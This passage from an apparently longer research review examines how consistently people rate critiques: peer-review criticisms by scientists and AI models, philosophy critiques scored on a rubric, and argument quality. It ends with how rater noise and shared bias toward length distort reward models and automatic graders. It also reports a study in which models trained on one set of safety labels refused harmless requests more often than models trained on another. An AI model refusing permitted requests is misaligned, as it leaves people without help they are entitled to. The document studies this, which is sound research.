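| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 42% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By raw agreement and AC1, the scientists agreed much more about correctness than about significance. By kappa, they agreed about equally on both.

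Kim and colleagues don't report chance agreement, but it follows from rearranging the formula for kappa:

*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

For correctness, chance agreement is (0.858 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 80%. It is this high because the scientists called 89% of the criticisms correct. Their agreement exceeded chance by 5.5 percentage points out of a possible 19.7. For significance, it exceeded chance by 18 points out of a possible 58. In both cases, this is roughly three-tenths of the possible improvement.

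Kim and colleagues rely on AC1 because most of the answers are "correct", and they describe agreement on correctness as "almost perfect". But when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. Both scientists called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and they split on the other 129. Someone who marked every criticism as correct would have matched a given scientist 89% of the time on average, more often than the scientists matched each other.

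The same problem is more extreme for agreement about evidence. The published figures imply that both scientists wanted more evidence for only about 8 of the 583 criticisms and disagreed on about 70.

Some disagreements about correctness probably came from how strictly the scientists read the question. One criticism concerned a paper about a blazar, a galaxy with a black hole that fires a jet toward Earth. The reviewer objected to how the authors had calculated the jet's power, but was mistaken about which formula they had used. One scientist rejected the criticism, while the other accepted it for its broader concern that the authors had applied a relationship for low-frequency measurements to a high-frequency one. The first scientist's rating fits the instructions better, since part of the criticism was wrong. A practice round might have prevented disagreements like this one.

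### How the number of answers affects the comparison

Raters chose among three levels for significance but only two answers for correctness. The published counts allow two of the significance levels to be merged, which makes the comparison fairer.

Both scientists considered 583 of the 743 criticisms at least marginally significant (the last row of the table) and another 55 "not significant". They therefore agreed on whether a criticism deserved to stay in the review in 638 cases, or 86%, the same as their raw agreement on correctness. AC1 is also nearly the same as for correctness, at 0.81, but kappa is between 0.43 and 0.45, well above the 0.28 for correctness.

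If "marginally significant" is instead grouped with "not significant", agreement on whether a criticism was fully significant is between 60% and 74%. The scientists disagreed about the significance of 298 criticisms, and for 193 of these, one chose "significant" and the other "marginally significant". So they mostly agreed about which criticisms were worth making, but often disagreed about which ones mattered a lot.

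The figures for significance also leave out the 36 criticisms that both scientists rejected as incorrect, on which they would presumably have agreed, and the 129 that only one of them rejected, many of which may have been contentious in other ways. If "incorrect" counts as a fourth answer alongside the three levels of significance, the scientists gave the same answer for 481 of the 908 criticisms, or 53%.

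### Criticisms written by AI and by people

Most of the 908 criticisms came from human reviewers. Kim and colleagues also report agreement separately for those written by AI.

| Question | Written by | Criticisms | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Is it correct? | People | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| How significant is it? | AI | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
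| How significant is it? | People | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Is there enough evidence? | AI | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Is there enough evidence? | People | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |

By all three measures, scientists agreed more on the correctness of AI-written criticisms than on their significance. In the combined data, kappa was about the same for the two questions only because human-written criticisms showed the opposite pattern.

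For AI-written criticisms, the difference in kappa between correctness and significance is probably not just sampling error. The usual formula gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.32 to 0.62 for correctness and 0.11 to 0.33 for significance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the criticisms concern only 27 papers and the same two scientists rated all the criticisms of a paper. The number of answers also matters. The scientists agreed that at least 230 of the 273 AI-written criticisms, or 84%, were worth keeping, which is close to their 87.6% agreement on correctness.

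The scientists were also much better at agreeing on which AI-written criticisms were wrong. The percentages imply the following counts:

| Written by | Both "correct" | Both "incorrect" | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 273 | 25 | 42 |
| People | 470 | 11 | 87 |

When one scientist called an AI-written criticism incorrect, the other agreed 54% of the time. For human-written criticisms, this fell to 20%.

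One likely reason is that the AI models had to write each criticism in a fixed format, stating a main point and then quoting the paper or other sources, with a comment on each quotation. This gives a scientist something definite to check. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The scientist who rated this criticism rejected it and cited the lines describing the correction. False claims that a paper had left something out were among the most common weaknesses that scientists noted in the AI reviews.

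Human reviewers often wrote more loosely. One reviewer of a chemistry paper asked whether it would be advisable to use certain other methods with the paper's technique, because this could be an important application. A scientist can say whether that is a good suggestion, but it is hard to say what would make it incorrect.

Kappa for significance was lower for AI-written criticisms because chance agreement was higher, at about 48% compared with 40% for human-written criticisms. Raw agreement was about the same for both. Chance agreement was higher because the AI models had been told to raise only major issues, and scientists gave most of the models' correct criticisms the top rating.

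### What disagreement means for the comparison of reviewers

The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's top-rated human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI models. But they rated the AI models' correct criticisms as more significant, averaging 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the top-rated human. In the paired comparison, GPT-5.2 led by 11.6 percentage points on the combined measure (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 20.3). The smaller leads of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro could easily be due to chance.

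To pass the combined measure, a criticism had to be correct, have enough evidence and receive the top rating for significance. The measure therefore depends heavily on the line between "significant" and "marginally significant", where the scientists disagreed most. Of the 908 criticisms with two ratings, at least 193 (21%) failed the measure by one scientist's ratings but could have passed by the other's.

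GPT-5.2's lead may still be real. The same scientist rated all the reviews of a paper, so a strict rater would have been strict with both people and AI. Random disagreement would mostly make a real difference harder to detect. A bigger concern is that the AI models could make only five criticisms, while human reviewers had no limit and one made 72. The limit may well have favored the AI models, because leaving out minor points usually raises the average significance of a reviewer's criticisms, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a stricter bar for AI.

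Disagreement between scientists may also make it harder to see how much more often the AI models were wrong than the human reviewers. In the papers with two sets of ratings, individual scientists marked 13.5% of AI-written criticisms and 9.6% of human-written ones as incorrect, a ratio of 1.4. If a criticism counts as incorrect only when both scientists rejected it, the shares are 7.4% and 1.9%, a ratio of almost four. Some human-written criticisms may have been too vague for a second scientist to refute, but many of the single rejections probably happened because one scientist was strict.

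Experts can agree that a criticism is correct even if few of them would have thought of it. Kim and colleagues used a language model to match criticisms of the same paper and estimated that only 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appear in another's review. Of the AI-written criticisms, 26% had no match in any human review. Scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, compared with 84% of the AI-written criticisms that a human reviewer had also raised. This supports the suspicion that many AI criticisms with no match in a human review are correct, as in the studies of code review.

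### A narrower definition of a good criticism

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to make judgments of quality more objective by considering only whether a criticism casts doubt on a paper's claims. They first asked seven AI researchers to rate criticisms and explain their ratings. After setting aside explanations based on novelty, clarity or how interesting a paper was, they found that all seven required a good criticism to rest on correct premises and raise a serious concern about a main claim or its central evidence.

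Three PhD students with more than three years' experience in AI research rated 226 criticisms of seven papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. People wrote some of the criticisms, and a language model wrote the rest.

| Question | Scale | Average correlation between students |
|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism sound? | Unsound, uncertain or sound | 0.640 |
| How directly does it challenge a main claim? | Four levels | 0.606 |
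| How severe is the problem? | Four levels | 0.557 |
| Does it meet both requirements? | Yes or no | 0.597 |

These figures are Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two people rank the criticisms. They can be high even when exact agreement is low. For a yes-or-no question, Spearman's correlation is never lower than a positive kappa, so the average kappa for the final question was at most about 0.60. If 27% of the criticisms met both requirements, as in the full dataset, a kappa of 0.60 would correspond to raw agreement of about 84%.

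The students agreed more about soundness (the flaw question) than about severity, but the correlations differed by only 0.08. With 226 criticisms, a single correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.04, so this is only weak evidence of a real difference.

The students' agreement on soundness seems much higher than the scientists' agreement on correctness in Kim and colleagues' study, where kappa was 0.28. The mix of criticisms could explain much of this difference. A language model labeled 45% of the criticisms in the full PaperCritic dataset as not sound, whereas the scientists judged only 11% of theirs incorrect. Ryu and colleagues also removed criticisms that cited outside sources or did not concern soundness. Their students could answer "uncertain" when unsure, but the scientists had to call a criticism incorrect if they had any doubt.

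The narrower definition also leaves out some of the reasons people disagree. A student who values a suggestion for making a paper clearer cannot record this on these scales. The correlation of 0.597 therefore measures how consistently three people can apply one definition of quality, and is weak evidence of whether they would choose the same criticisms to send to an author.

### Agreement about whole reviews written by people

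People also disagree about critiques written by humans. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked participants in NeurIPS 2022, another machine-learning conference, to rate reviews of submitted papers. 7,740 people rated 9,870 reviews. They gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7 and separate scores for understanding, coverage, support for its claims and constructiveness.

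When two people had both rated the same two reviews, they agreed about which was better roughly 70% of the time, excluding ties. Ties made up 29% of comparisons for the overall score, and breaking them at random would lower agreement to about 64%. The 70% figure is similar to what an earlier study found when reviewers compared the papers themselves, so people seem to agree about reviews roughly as often as they agree about papers. OpenAI's contractors likewise agreed equally often about critiques and summaries.

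Disagreement was also about 30% for each of the four separate scores. People did not clearly agree more on the score for support, which partly concerns whether a review's factual arguments are correct, than on the score for constructiveness. A review contains many claims, so the support score combines many questions about individual flaws with a judgment about how much each one matters.

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether evaluators weighed the four scores differently, as the programmer and the teacher did in the earlier example. They fitted a common rule for turning the four scores into an overall score. Evaluators' overall scores differed from the rule's by about 0.45 points on average, so they did weigh the qualities somewhat differently. But they also disagreed about each quality on its own, so different weights can't be the main explanation for their disagreement.

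A second model divided the variation in overall scores into three parts. For evaluators who had not handled the paper at the conference, differences in the quality of the reviews accounted for only about 34% of the variation. Another 15% came from some evaluators being more generous than others, and the remaining 50% was specific to one person's score for one review. Averaging several evaluators' scores would reduce the last two parts.

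Authors were especially unreliable judges of reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews, each with one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection. The two reviews in a pair were similar in length and had similar scores from other people, but authors rated the favorable one 1.4 points higher on average. If a study asks authors to judge AI critiques of their own work, the more flattering critic could therefore score higher.

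### Padding a review raises its score

Goldberg and colleagues also tested whether people score longer reviews higher even if the extra text adds nothing. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating points, copying in the paper's abstract and adding filler such as "Let me now discuss what I perceive are the cons of the paper". They randomly assigned 458 people to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

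The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average, and the originals scored 3.73. If one person rated the padded version and another the original, the padded one had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, with ties broken at random. On the five-point scales for separate qualities, padding raised the score for coverage by 0.83 points, but the scores for understanding, support and constructiveness by only 0.25 to 0.37. Some evaluators may have felt that a review with a longer summary covered the paper more fully, but that can't easily explain why they also thought its claims were better supported.

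An agreement rate would barely reveal this bias. Suppose two raters each compare an original review with its padded version, and each independently has a 64% chance of preferring the padded one. They would agree 54% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, yet the padded review would be preferred in 64% of comparisons. OpenAI's contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones at a similar rate, 63%. Length may have mattered less in that study, because contractors saw the critiques side by side and were instructed to favor concise ones.

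Length could also have affected the ratings in Kim and colleagues' study. The AI models had to write five to seven sentences about each quotation, while a human reviewer's criticism was sometimes only two sentences long. The extra text may have made the AI-written criticisms seem more significant or better supported. But the scientists didn't reward length in every respect. They judged the AI models' criticisms to be correct less often than those of the top-rated human reviewers, and they sometimes complained that AI reviews were vague or wordy. Having scientists rate shortened versions of the same criticisms could show whether length mattered.

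## Critiques of arguments and explanations rated with a rubric

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the idea that people can agree about how good an argument is even if they disagree about its conclusion. Few of the big debates in philosophy have ended, but both sides often accept that a particular argument is important. The raters had a long rubric that defined each score. People who disagree about a critique of code can settle it by running the program, but nothing similar can settle a dispute over a critique of utilitarianism. The ratings are therefore a good test of whether detailed instructions can produce agreement where there is no ground truth.

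### Nearly identical scores

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't lead to a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset claims to have found a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true whatever Bertie ought to do. A second critique is that the problem is in premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

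Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, so the three raters didn't agree merely because the case was easy.

Cooper and colleagues don't report a separate agreement coefficient for each dimension, but they print the individual scores for five critiques. The table shows the lowest and highest score each critique received.

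| Critique of | Raters | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Dahlia, premise 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Aunt Dahlia, premise 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Approval voting | 4 | 0.33–0.50 | 0.55–0.94 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Money and freedom | 4 | 1.00 | 0.30–0.83 | 0.34–0.95 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.35–0.78 |
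| Ethnic housing quotas | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20–0.70 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.13–0.70 |

All the raters also agreed that none of the five critiques contained dead weight, meaning text that contributes nothing to the argument. The last two critiques are in the table as examples of disagreement, so raters were far apart less often than the table suggests.

Ratings of strength, which is a question of quality, varied more than ratings of correctness in two of the five cases and less in two others. Raters with different intuitions can disagree about correctness as well as strength because, under the rubric, they judge claims about what is intuitive partly by their own intuitions. For example, the critique about money and freedom responds to the position that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because nobody is interfering with them. The critique compares somebody born without legs with somebody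 whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is more natural to call them equally unfree. Cooper gave it 0.34 for correctness, and the other three raters gave it at least 0.90.

### Why raters can agree on a product

Centrality measures how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would lower this to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength measures how fully the critique refutes the claims it attacks. Multiplying the two gives the extent to which the critique refutes the whole position.

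It is often unclear which claim a critique is aimed at. For example, a critic might write that approval voting fails a very important criterion, when the criterion doesn't matter much. One rater may think the critique targets the claim that approval voting is a good system, and give it 0.9 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another may think it targets the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and give it 0.1 for centrality and 0.9 for strength. The raters differ by 0.8 on both scales, but centrality multiplied by strength is 0.09 for both.

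The real critique of approval voting shows the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. Cooper rated its centrality 0.50 and its strength 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden rated them 0.34 and 0.94. The products of the two scores are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they compare raters only on the product.

The closer agreement on products is partly a result of arithmetic. If two people chose every score at random between 0 and 1, they would differ by an average of 0.33 for strength and for centrality, but only 0.24 for the product of the two. Even so, 0.34 and 0.32 are much closer than chance would explain.

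### How far apart the raters were

Cooper and colleagues combine the differences between two sets of ratings into a single number, where |Δ| is the absolute difference on each item:

difference = 0.5|Δ overall| + 0.2|Δ (strength × centrality)| + 0.1|Δ correctness| + 0.1|Δ clarity| + 0.05|Δ dead weight| + 0.05|Δ single issue|

"Single issue" records whether the critique sticks to one point. If the person whose ratings serve as the reference gave a clarity score below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, and they have equal weight.

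By this formula, Cooper and Finnveden differed by 0.01 on approval voting, while Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld differed by 0.40 on money and freedom. The average difference from Cooper's first ratings was 0.139 for Oesterheld (209 critiques), 0.151 for Linh Chi Nguyen (103) and 0.159 for Alexander Kastner (127).

Clarity, dead weight and single issue make up a fifth of the overall score. If raters always agreed on those three, an average difference of 0.139 would mean a difference of about 0.17 on everything else. Cooper's overall scores for two critiques of the same position differed by about 0.35 on average, since the penalty for ranking critiques at random was 0.173, which is half the average difference. Two raters' scores for the same critique were therefore about half as far apart as one rater's scores for two different critiques. By the logic of Krippendorff's alpha, this puts agreement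 at very roughly 0.5, well above chance but far from the near-unanimity of the Aunt Dahlia example.

### What rereading and discussion changed

Cooper and colleagues tested how much of the disagreement careful work could remove, using a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated some. The raters first worked without seeing one another's scores. They then discussed the critiques for seven or eight hours over two meetings, about nine minutes per critique, and spent more time discussing them in writing. They were told to change a score only because of an argument about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed.

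Raters' scores differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. These numbers make the agreement look a little closer than it was, because the average includes each rater's own final scores. If the remaining differences between four raters were independent and normally distributed, two of them would still differ from each other by about 0.1.

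First ratings predicted the final order of critiques well. When a rater puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, the penalty is the gap between the critiques' final scores. The raters' average penalties were between 0.007 and 0.024, far below the 0.173 for random ranking on the full dataset.

Much of the improvement may not have required a meeting. Before seeing the others' scores, Cooper reread most of the critiques and checked her ratings. This reduced the gap between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, roughly 70% to 85% of her total improvement. She could also see AI judges' ratings, but felt they helped much less than rereading. The margins of error are wide, but the result suggests that many first disagreements came from lapses of attention, the one source of variation that Guerdan and colleagues count as error.

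The causes of large disagreements differed between dimensions. On correctness, a rater had often misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims was right, and these disagreements were usually easy to settle. Disagreements were harder to settle when they concerned what the position or critique meant, or how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. After discussion, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters, so one rater might still give 0.4 and another 0.7. In the middle of the strength scale, raters sometimes couldn't find any concrete reason for a gap of that size.

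Three large disagreements remained. In one, raters found each other's reading of the text implausible. In another, over the critique about money and freedom, they had different intuitions. The third was over a critique of a proposal for the state to enforce ethnic quotas in housing. The critique said that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and raters disagreed about whether anybody making the proposal would already have taken that objection into account.

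The rubric also left unclear how much background knowledge to assume. One position in the dataset is that selecting a deaf embryo is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique replies with a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. The reply seems fairly strong at first, because the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. But philosophers know of serious objections to such views, and the raters sometimes disagreed about how much to mark the critique down for them.

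Disagreement about conclusions was less of a problem than disagreement about interpretation. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true still agreed closely on how strong the critique was. This supports the idea behind the dataset, but it is only one case.

### How far the result applies to other people

Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so at least 439 of the 951 critiques have only one rating. Nobody knows whether a second person would agree with those ratings. The raters were also close collaborators. Those other than Cooper usually knew when they were rating the test set, which may have made them more careful.

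The raters could not see who had written a critique, but it was often obvious when a model had. Critiques by models were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. Two raters who had noticed this pattern could agree quite well without following the arguments. But the researchers picked many of the 478 model-written critiques because their best AI judges disagreed about them, which probably made those critiques harder to rate than average.

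### Naming the type of flaw

Other researchers have tried to make judgments easier by breaking them into smaller parts. Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023), in *Digital Socrates*, asked crowd workers to judge the explanations that language models gave for their answers to science and common-sense questions. Before seeing any critiques, the workers chose which of eight types of flaw an explanation had, such as "incorrect information" or "incorrect reasoning", and scored the explanation from 0 to 5. They then rated AI-written critiques of the explanation from 0 to 3.

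Gu and colleagues report that in 91.9% of cases, at least two workers named the same type of flaw. This standard is very easy to meet, because three workers judged each explanation in the evaluation set and each could name several types. The table shows how often at least two of three people would match if they answered at random.

| What each person names | At least two match by chance |
|---|---|
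| One type, all eight equally common | 34% |
| One type, with realistic frequencies | 76% |
| Two types, all eight equally common | 89% |
| Three types | 100% |

The second row uses the mix of flaws in Llama 2 70B's wrong answers to science questions. Of those flaws, 53% were incorrect information, 25% incorrect reasoning, 11% misunderstanding, and 8% an answer that didn't match the explanation. The last row is 100% because three people who each name three types can avoid a match only if there are at least nine types.

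Even if each worker named only one type, the figure could reflect raw agreement as low as 31%, because one matching pair out of three is enough to count. The labels also overlap. When a student model concluded from a breaking pencil tip that the paper was weak, two AI critics quoted the same sentence as the main flaw, but one called it incorrect reasoning and the other called it a misunderstanding.

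The workers' scores for explanations are better evidence of agreement. In 89% of cases, every worker's score was within one point of the average for that explanation. If workers chose among the six scores at random, this would happen 28% of the time. The real chance level is higher, because scores for explanations of correct answers were mostly close to 5.

Neither figure describes the ratings of the critiques. Gu and colleagues report only that crowd workers rated 92% of critiques as good, while two of the researchers rated 86% as good. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement. If both groups had rated the same critiques, they could have agreed on anywhere from 78% to 94% of them, and chance alone would produce 80% agreement.

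### Splitting a critique into statements

In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) divided critiques more finely, using GPT-4 to split each one into atomic statements, which make one point each. Two postgraduate students labeled every statement as true or false. They also split a reference critique written by GPT-4 in the same way and marked which of its points the original critique covered. A third student reviewed their labels and settled any differences.

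Another student then labeled samples of 100 statements. The kappas in the table are estimates based on the assumption that this student answered "yes" as often as "yes" appears in the settled labels.

| Question | Critique written by | Match with settled labels | Share of "yes" | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | People | 90% | 88% | 0.54 |
| Is the statement true? | AI | 86% | 72% | 0.65 |
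| Does the critique cover the reference point? | People | 86% | 49% | 0.72 |
| Does the critique cover the reference point? | AI | 85% | 53% | 0.70 |

The highest raw agreement has the lowest kappa because nearly all the statements in human critiques were true. As in the studies of code review, comparing a critique with a list seems somewhat easier than judging whether its claims are true, but the samples are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Two ordinary raters would probably agree less often than this, since a third student had already corrected some of the mistakes in the settled labels.

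Splitting a critique into separate points doesn't account for how much each point matters. In one example from the paper, a model was asked who the injured athlete in bed is, given that the injury is why Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick. The model answered "Kevin", which is wrong. An AI critique called this answer correct but said the justification was unclear. Five of the critique's seven statements count as true, and it covers two of the five points in the reference critique. Raters could agree on all of these labels and still give a middling score to a critique that missed the only important error.

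The same method would remove the disagreement between the programmer and the teacher over critiques A and B of the `n_lists` function. It would give B full marks for truth because both of its nitpicks are true, and A only partial marks because of its false claim about a crash. But it would do this by treating every statement as equally important, which neither the programmer nor the teacher believes.

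### Scores for whole critiques

*CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark by Lan, Zhang and colleagues, instead scored each critique as a whole. It covers nine tasks, from translation and chat to mathematics and code. The average correlation between human raters was 0.79 for critiques of a single answer and 0.77 for critiques comparing two answers, but 0.87 for revised answers. Yu and colleagues' students likewise agreed more about revised answers than about critiques.

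The correlations are high partly because the critics ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models, and people find it easy to rank a good critique above a nearly useless one. The annotators also went through repeated training, and the researchers inspected 5% of their work, sending it back if it contained too many errors. *CriticEval* and the two studies before it used critiques from models that are now several generations old. Errors in newer critiques may be subtler, which would probably make agreement harder.

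In *Large Language Models Are Active Critics in NLG Evaluation* (2024), people rated AI-written explanations on several scales, including clarity, relevance, accuracy and usefulness. The paper reports a single alpha of 0.65 for these ratings rather than one for each scale, so readers can't tell whether people agreed more about accuracy than about usefulness.

### Experts and novices rating arguments

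Agreement about the quality of arguments is fairly low even when no critique is involved. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) compared expert and novice ratings of 320 short arguments from online debates, on questions such as whether television is better than books. Wachsmuth and colleagues had collected the expert ratings in 2017 from three people, chosen out of seven for their agreement in a pilot study. Both groups rated 15 dimensions of quality as low, medium or high. The novices were students who received simplified definitions.

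| Dimension | Alpha, experts | Alpha, novices |
|---|---|---|
| Are the premises believable? | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Are the premises relevant to the conclusion? | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Is the language clear? | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Does it rebut enough counterarguments? | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Overall quality | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| All 15 dimensions together | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The experts agreed more about overall quality than about 13 of the 14 narrower dimensions. The dimension closest to a question about flaws is whether the premises are believable. Compared with overall quality, the experts agreed less about this dimension, and the novices agreed only slightly more.

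The definitions also didn't produce close agreement between experts and novices. Alpha between the two groups was only 0.25, lower than within either group. Selection explains some of this gap, because Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three most consistent sets of ratings when an argument had more than three from novices, and the experts had passed the pilot study. But the gap also suggests that people who share a background may apply a rubric in ways that others don't, which is the main reason to be cautious about the close agreement among Cooper and her collaborators. A direct test would be to give their rubric to philosophers who didn't help write it and compare the philosophers' first ratings with the published ones.

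## What disagreement does to training and automatic grading

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on contractors' preferences, and researchers often test an automatic grader by how well it matches a human rater. In both cases they treat one person's answer as correct, although another person would often have answered differently. A simple model gives a rough estimate of the harm.

### If raters make independent errors

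Suppose that one critique in every pair is truly better, and that each rater picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so *q* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

This gives the 0.85 estimated earlier for OpenAI's contractors, who agreed on 75% of comparisons between critiques of summaries. The equation has a second solution, 0.15, in which raters usually pick the worse critique, and the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

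A perfect automatic grader would match one of these raters only 85% of the time, because the rater is wrong on the other 15% of pairs. A grader exactly as accurate as that rater would match the rater 75% of the time.

Random errors also pull win rates toward 50%. If a new critic writes the better critique in 70% of pairs, and raters pick the better critique 85% of the time, they will prefer the new critic in 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64% of pairs. Its lead over 50% shrinks from 20 points to 14, so researchers need about twice as many comparisons to detect it.

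Voting removes many of the errors. If each rater is right with probability *q* = 0.85, a majority of three is right with probability *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*), or 94%. A perfect grader therefore scores 94% against a majority of three, instead of 85% against a single person.

| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of one rater | A true 70% win rate appears as | Accuracy of a majority of three | Comparisons needed, relative to perfect raters |
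|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 55% | 68% | 17 times |
| 61% | 73% | 59% | 83% | 4.5 times |
| 75% | 85% | 64% | 94% | 2 times |
| 90% | 95% | 68% | 99% | 1.25 times |

Independent errors mostly increase the number of labels needed for training. Raters still choose the better critique more often than the worse one, so a reward model can in principle learn the right preferences from enough labels. Developers can also have two people rate every pair and drop the pairs they disagree on. At 75% agreement, this removes a quarter of the pairs, but 97% of the remaining labels are right. The dropped pairs are probably the difficult ones, as they were in the mathematics data, so the reward model would learn little about them.

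### If raters share a bias

Raters who all like long or confident critiques will make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20% of pairs, the worse critique is longer and sounds more confident. If raters pick the better critique only 45% of the time on those pairs but 95% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is still 85%.

| | Independent errors | Shared liking for length |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one rater | 85% | 85% |
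| Agreement between two raters | 75% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 94% | 88% |
| Accuracy of a very large panel's majority | 100% | 80% |
| Perfect grader's match with one rater | 85% | 85% |
| Match of a grader that always picks the more popular critique | 85% | 87% |

The bias toward longer critiques raises agreement without making raters more accurate. If accuracy, *q*, varies between pairs, agreement rises by twice the variance of *q*, whatever causes the variation. Adding raters here eventually makes the panel's verdicts less accurate, because a very large panel picks the longer critique on all of the misleading pairs.

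The last two rows matter most for automatic grading. A grader that has learned the raters' bias is right on only 80% of pairs, but it agrees with the raters more often than a perfect grader does, and more often than they agree with one another. If developers choose the grader that agrees most often with people, they will choose the biased one.

A reward model trained on such judgments could realistically learn to favor length, since padded reviews had a 64% chance of outscoring the originals in the NeurIPS experiment. Larger training sets wouldn't help, because the model would only learn that preference more precisely.

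Two sets of labels can agree fairly often and still train models that behave differently. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compares labels from a set of rules with labels from a language-model judge. The two sets agreed on 350 of 443 pairs, or 79%. Models trained on the rule-based labels refused harmless requests 5.1 percentage points less often than models trained on the judge's labels (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5). The interval reflects variation between five training runs on the same pairs, so another set of pairs might give a different gap. The 79% may be too high, because both methods relied on the same language model.

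### If neither critique is truly better

The programmer and the teacher disagreed about the two critiques of `n_lists`, though neither made a mistake. Suppose 70% of readers share the programmer's priorities and 30% share the teacher's. Two randomly chosen readers then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The formula for *q* gives 70%, but here that is only the share of readers who prefer critique A.

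A vote among such readers measures which critique is more popular with the panel. A large panel will choose A nearly every time, and a critic trained on the panel's choices would write for programmers even when its user is a teacher. Replacing enough programmers with teachers would reverse the result, even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

A 70% win rate could therefore mean several things. If all raters agree, the new critic is better on 70% of pairs. If they agree only 58% of the time, perhaps 70% of people prefer the new critic on every pair, or perhaps it is better on every pair and each rater makes a random error 30% of the time. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the last two cases, because people with stable preferences will repeat their answers, while people who err at random will repeat them only about 58% of the time.

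### Does a judge that matches human agreement judge well?

Researchers often defend an automatic grader by reporting that it agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, got this result but explain why they don't rely on it.

Redpine, a company that gives AI models access to research papers, tested whether this access improved answers to medical questions. Each question came with two to four facts that a good answer should state, for example that stroke risk rises with frailty in certain heart patients. Checking an answer for these facts resembles checking whether a critique caught a known flaw. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev, each decided whether an answer stated, contradicted or didn't address each fact. Three biomedical experts then judged a sample of the answers in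 the same way.

| Who is compared | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and an expert | 0.59 |
| Jev and an expert | 0.55 |

Both judges agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with one another. If errors are independent, a judge that makes fewer mistakes than a single expert would be expected to do this. For yes-or-no questions where all raters say "yes" about equally often, the kappa between two raters is then the product of each rater's kappa with the truth. Two equally good experts with a kappa of 0.48 between them would each have a kappa of about 0.69 with the truth, and Sonnet 5 would have about 0.85. These figures are only approximate because the labels had three possible answers.

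On the same assumptions, a perfect judge would have a kappa of 0.69 with each expert. A judge that only matches the human agreement of 0.48 is therefore well below the best score it could get.

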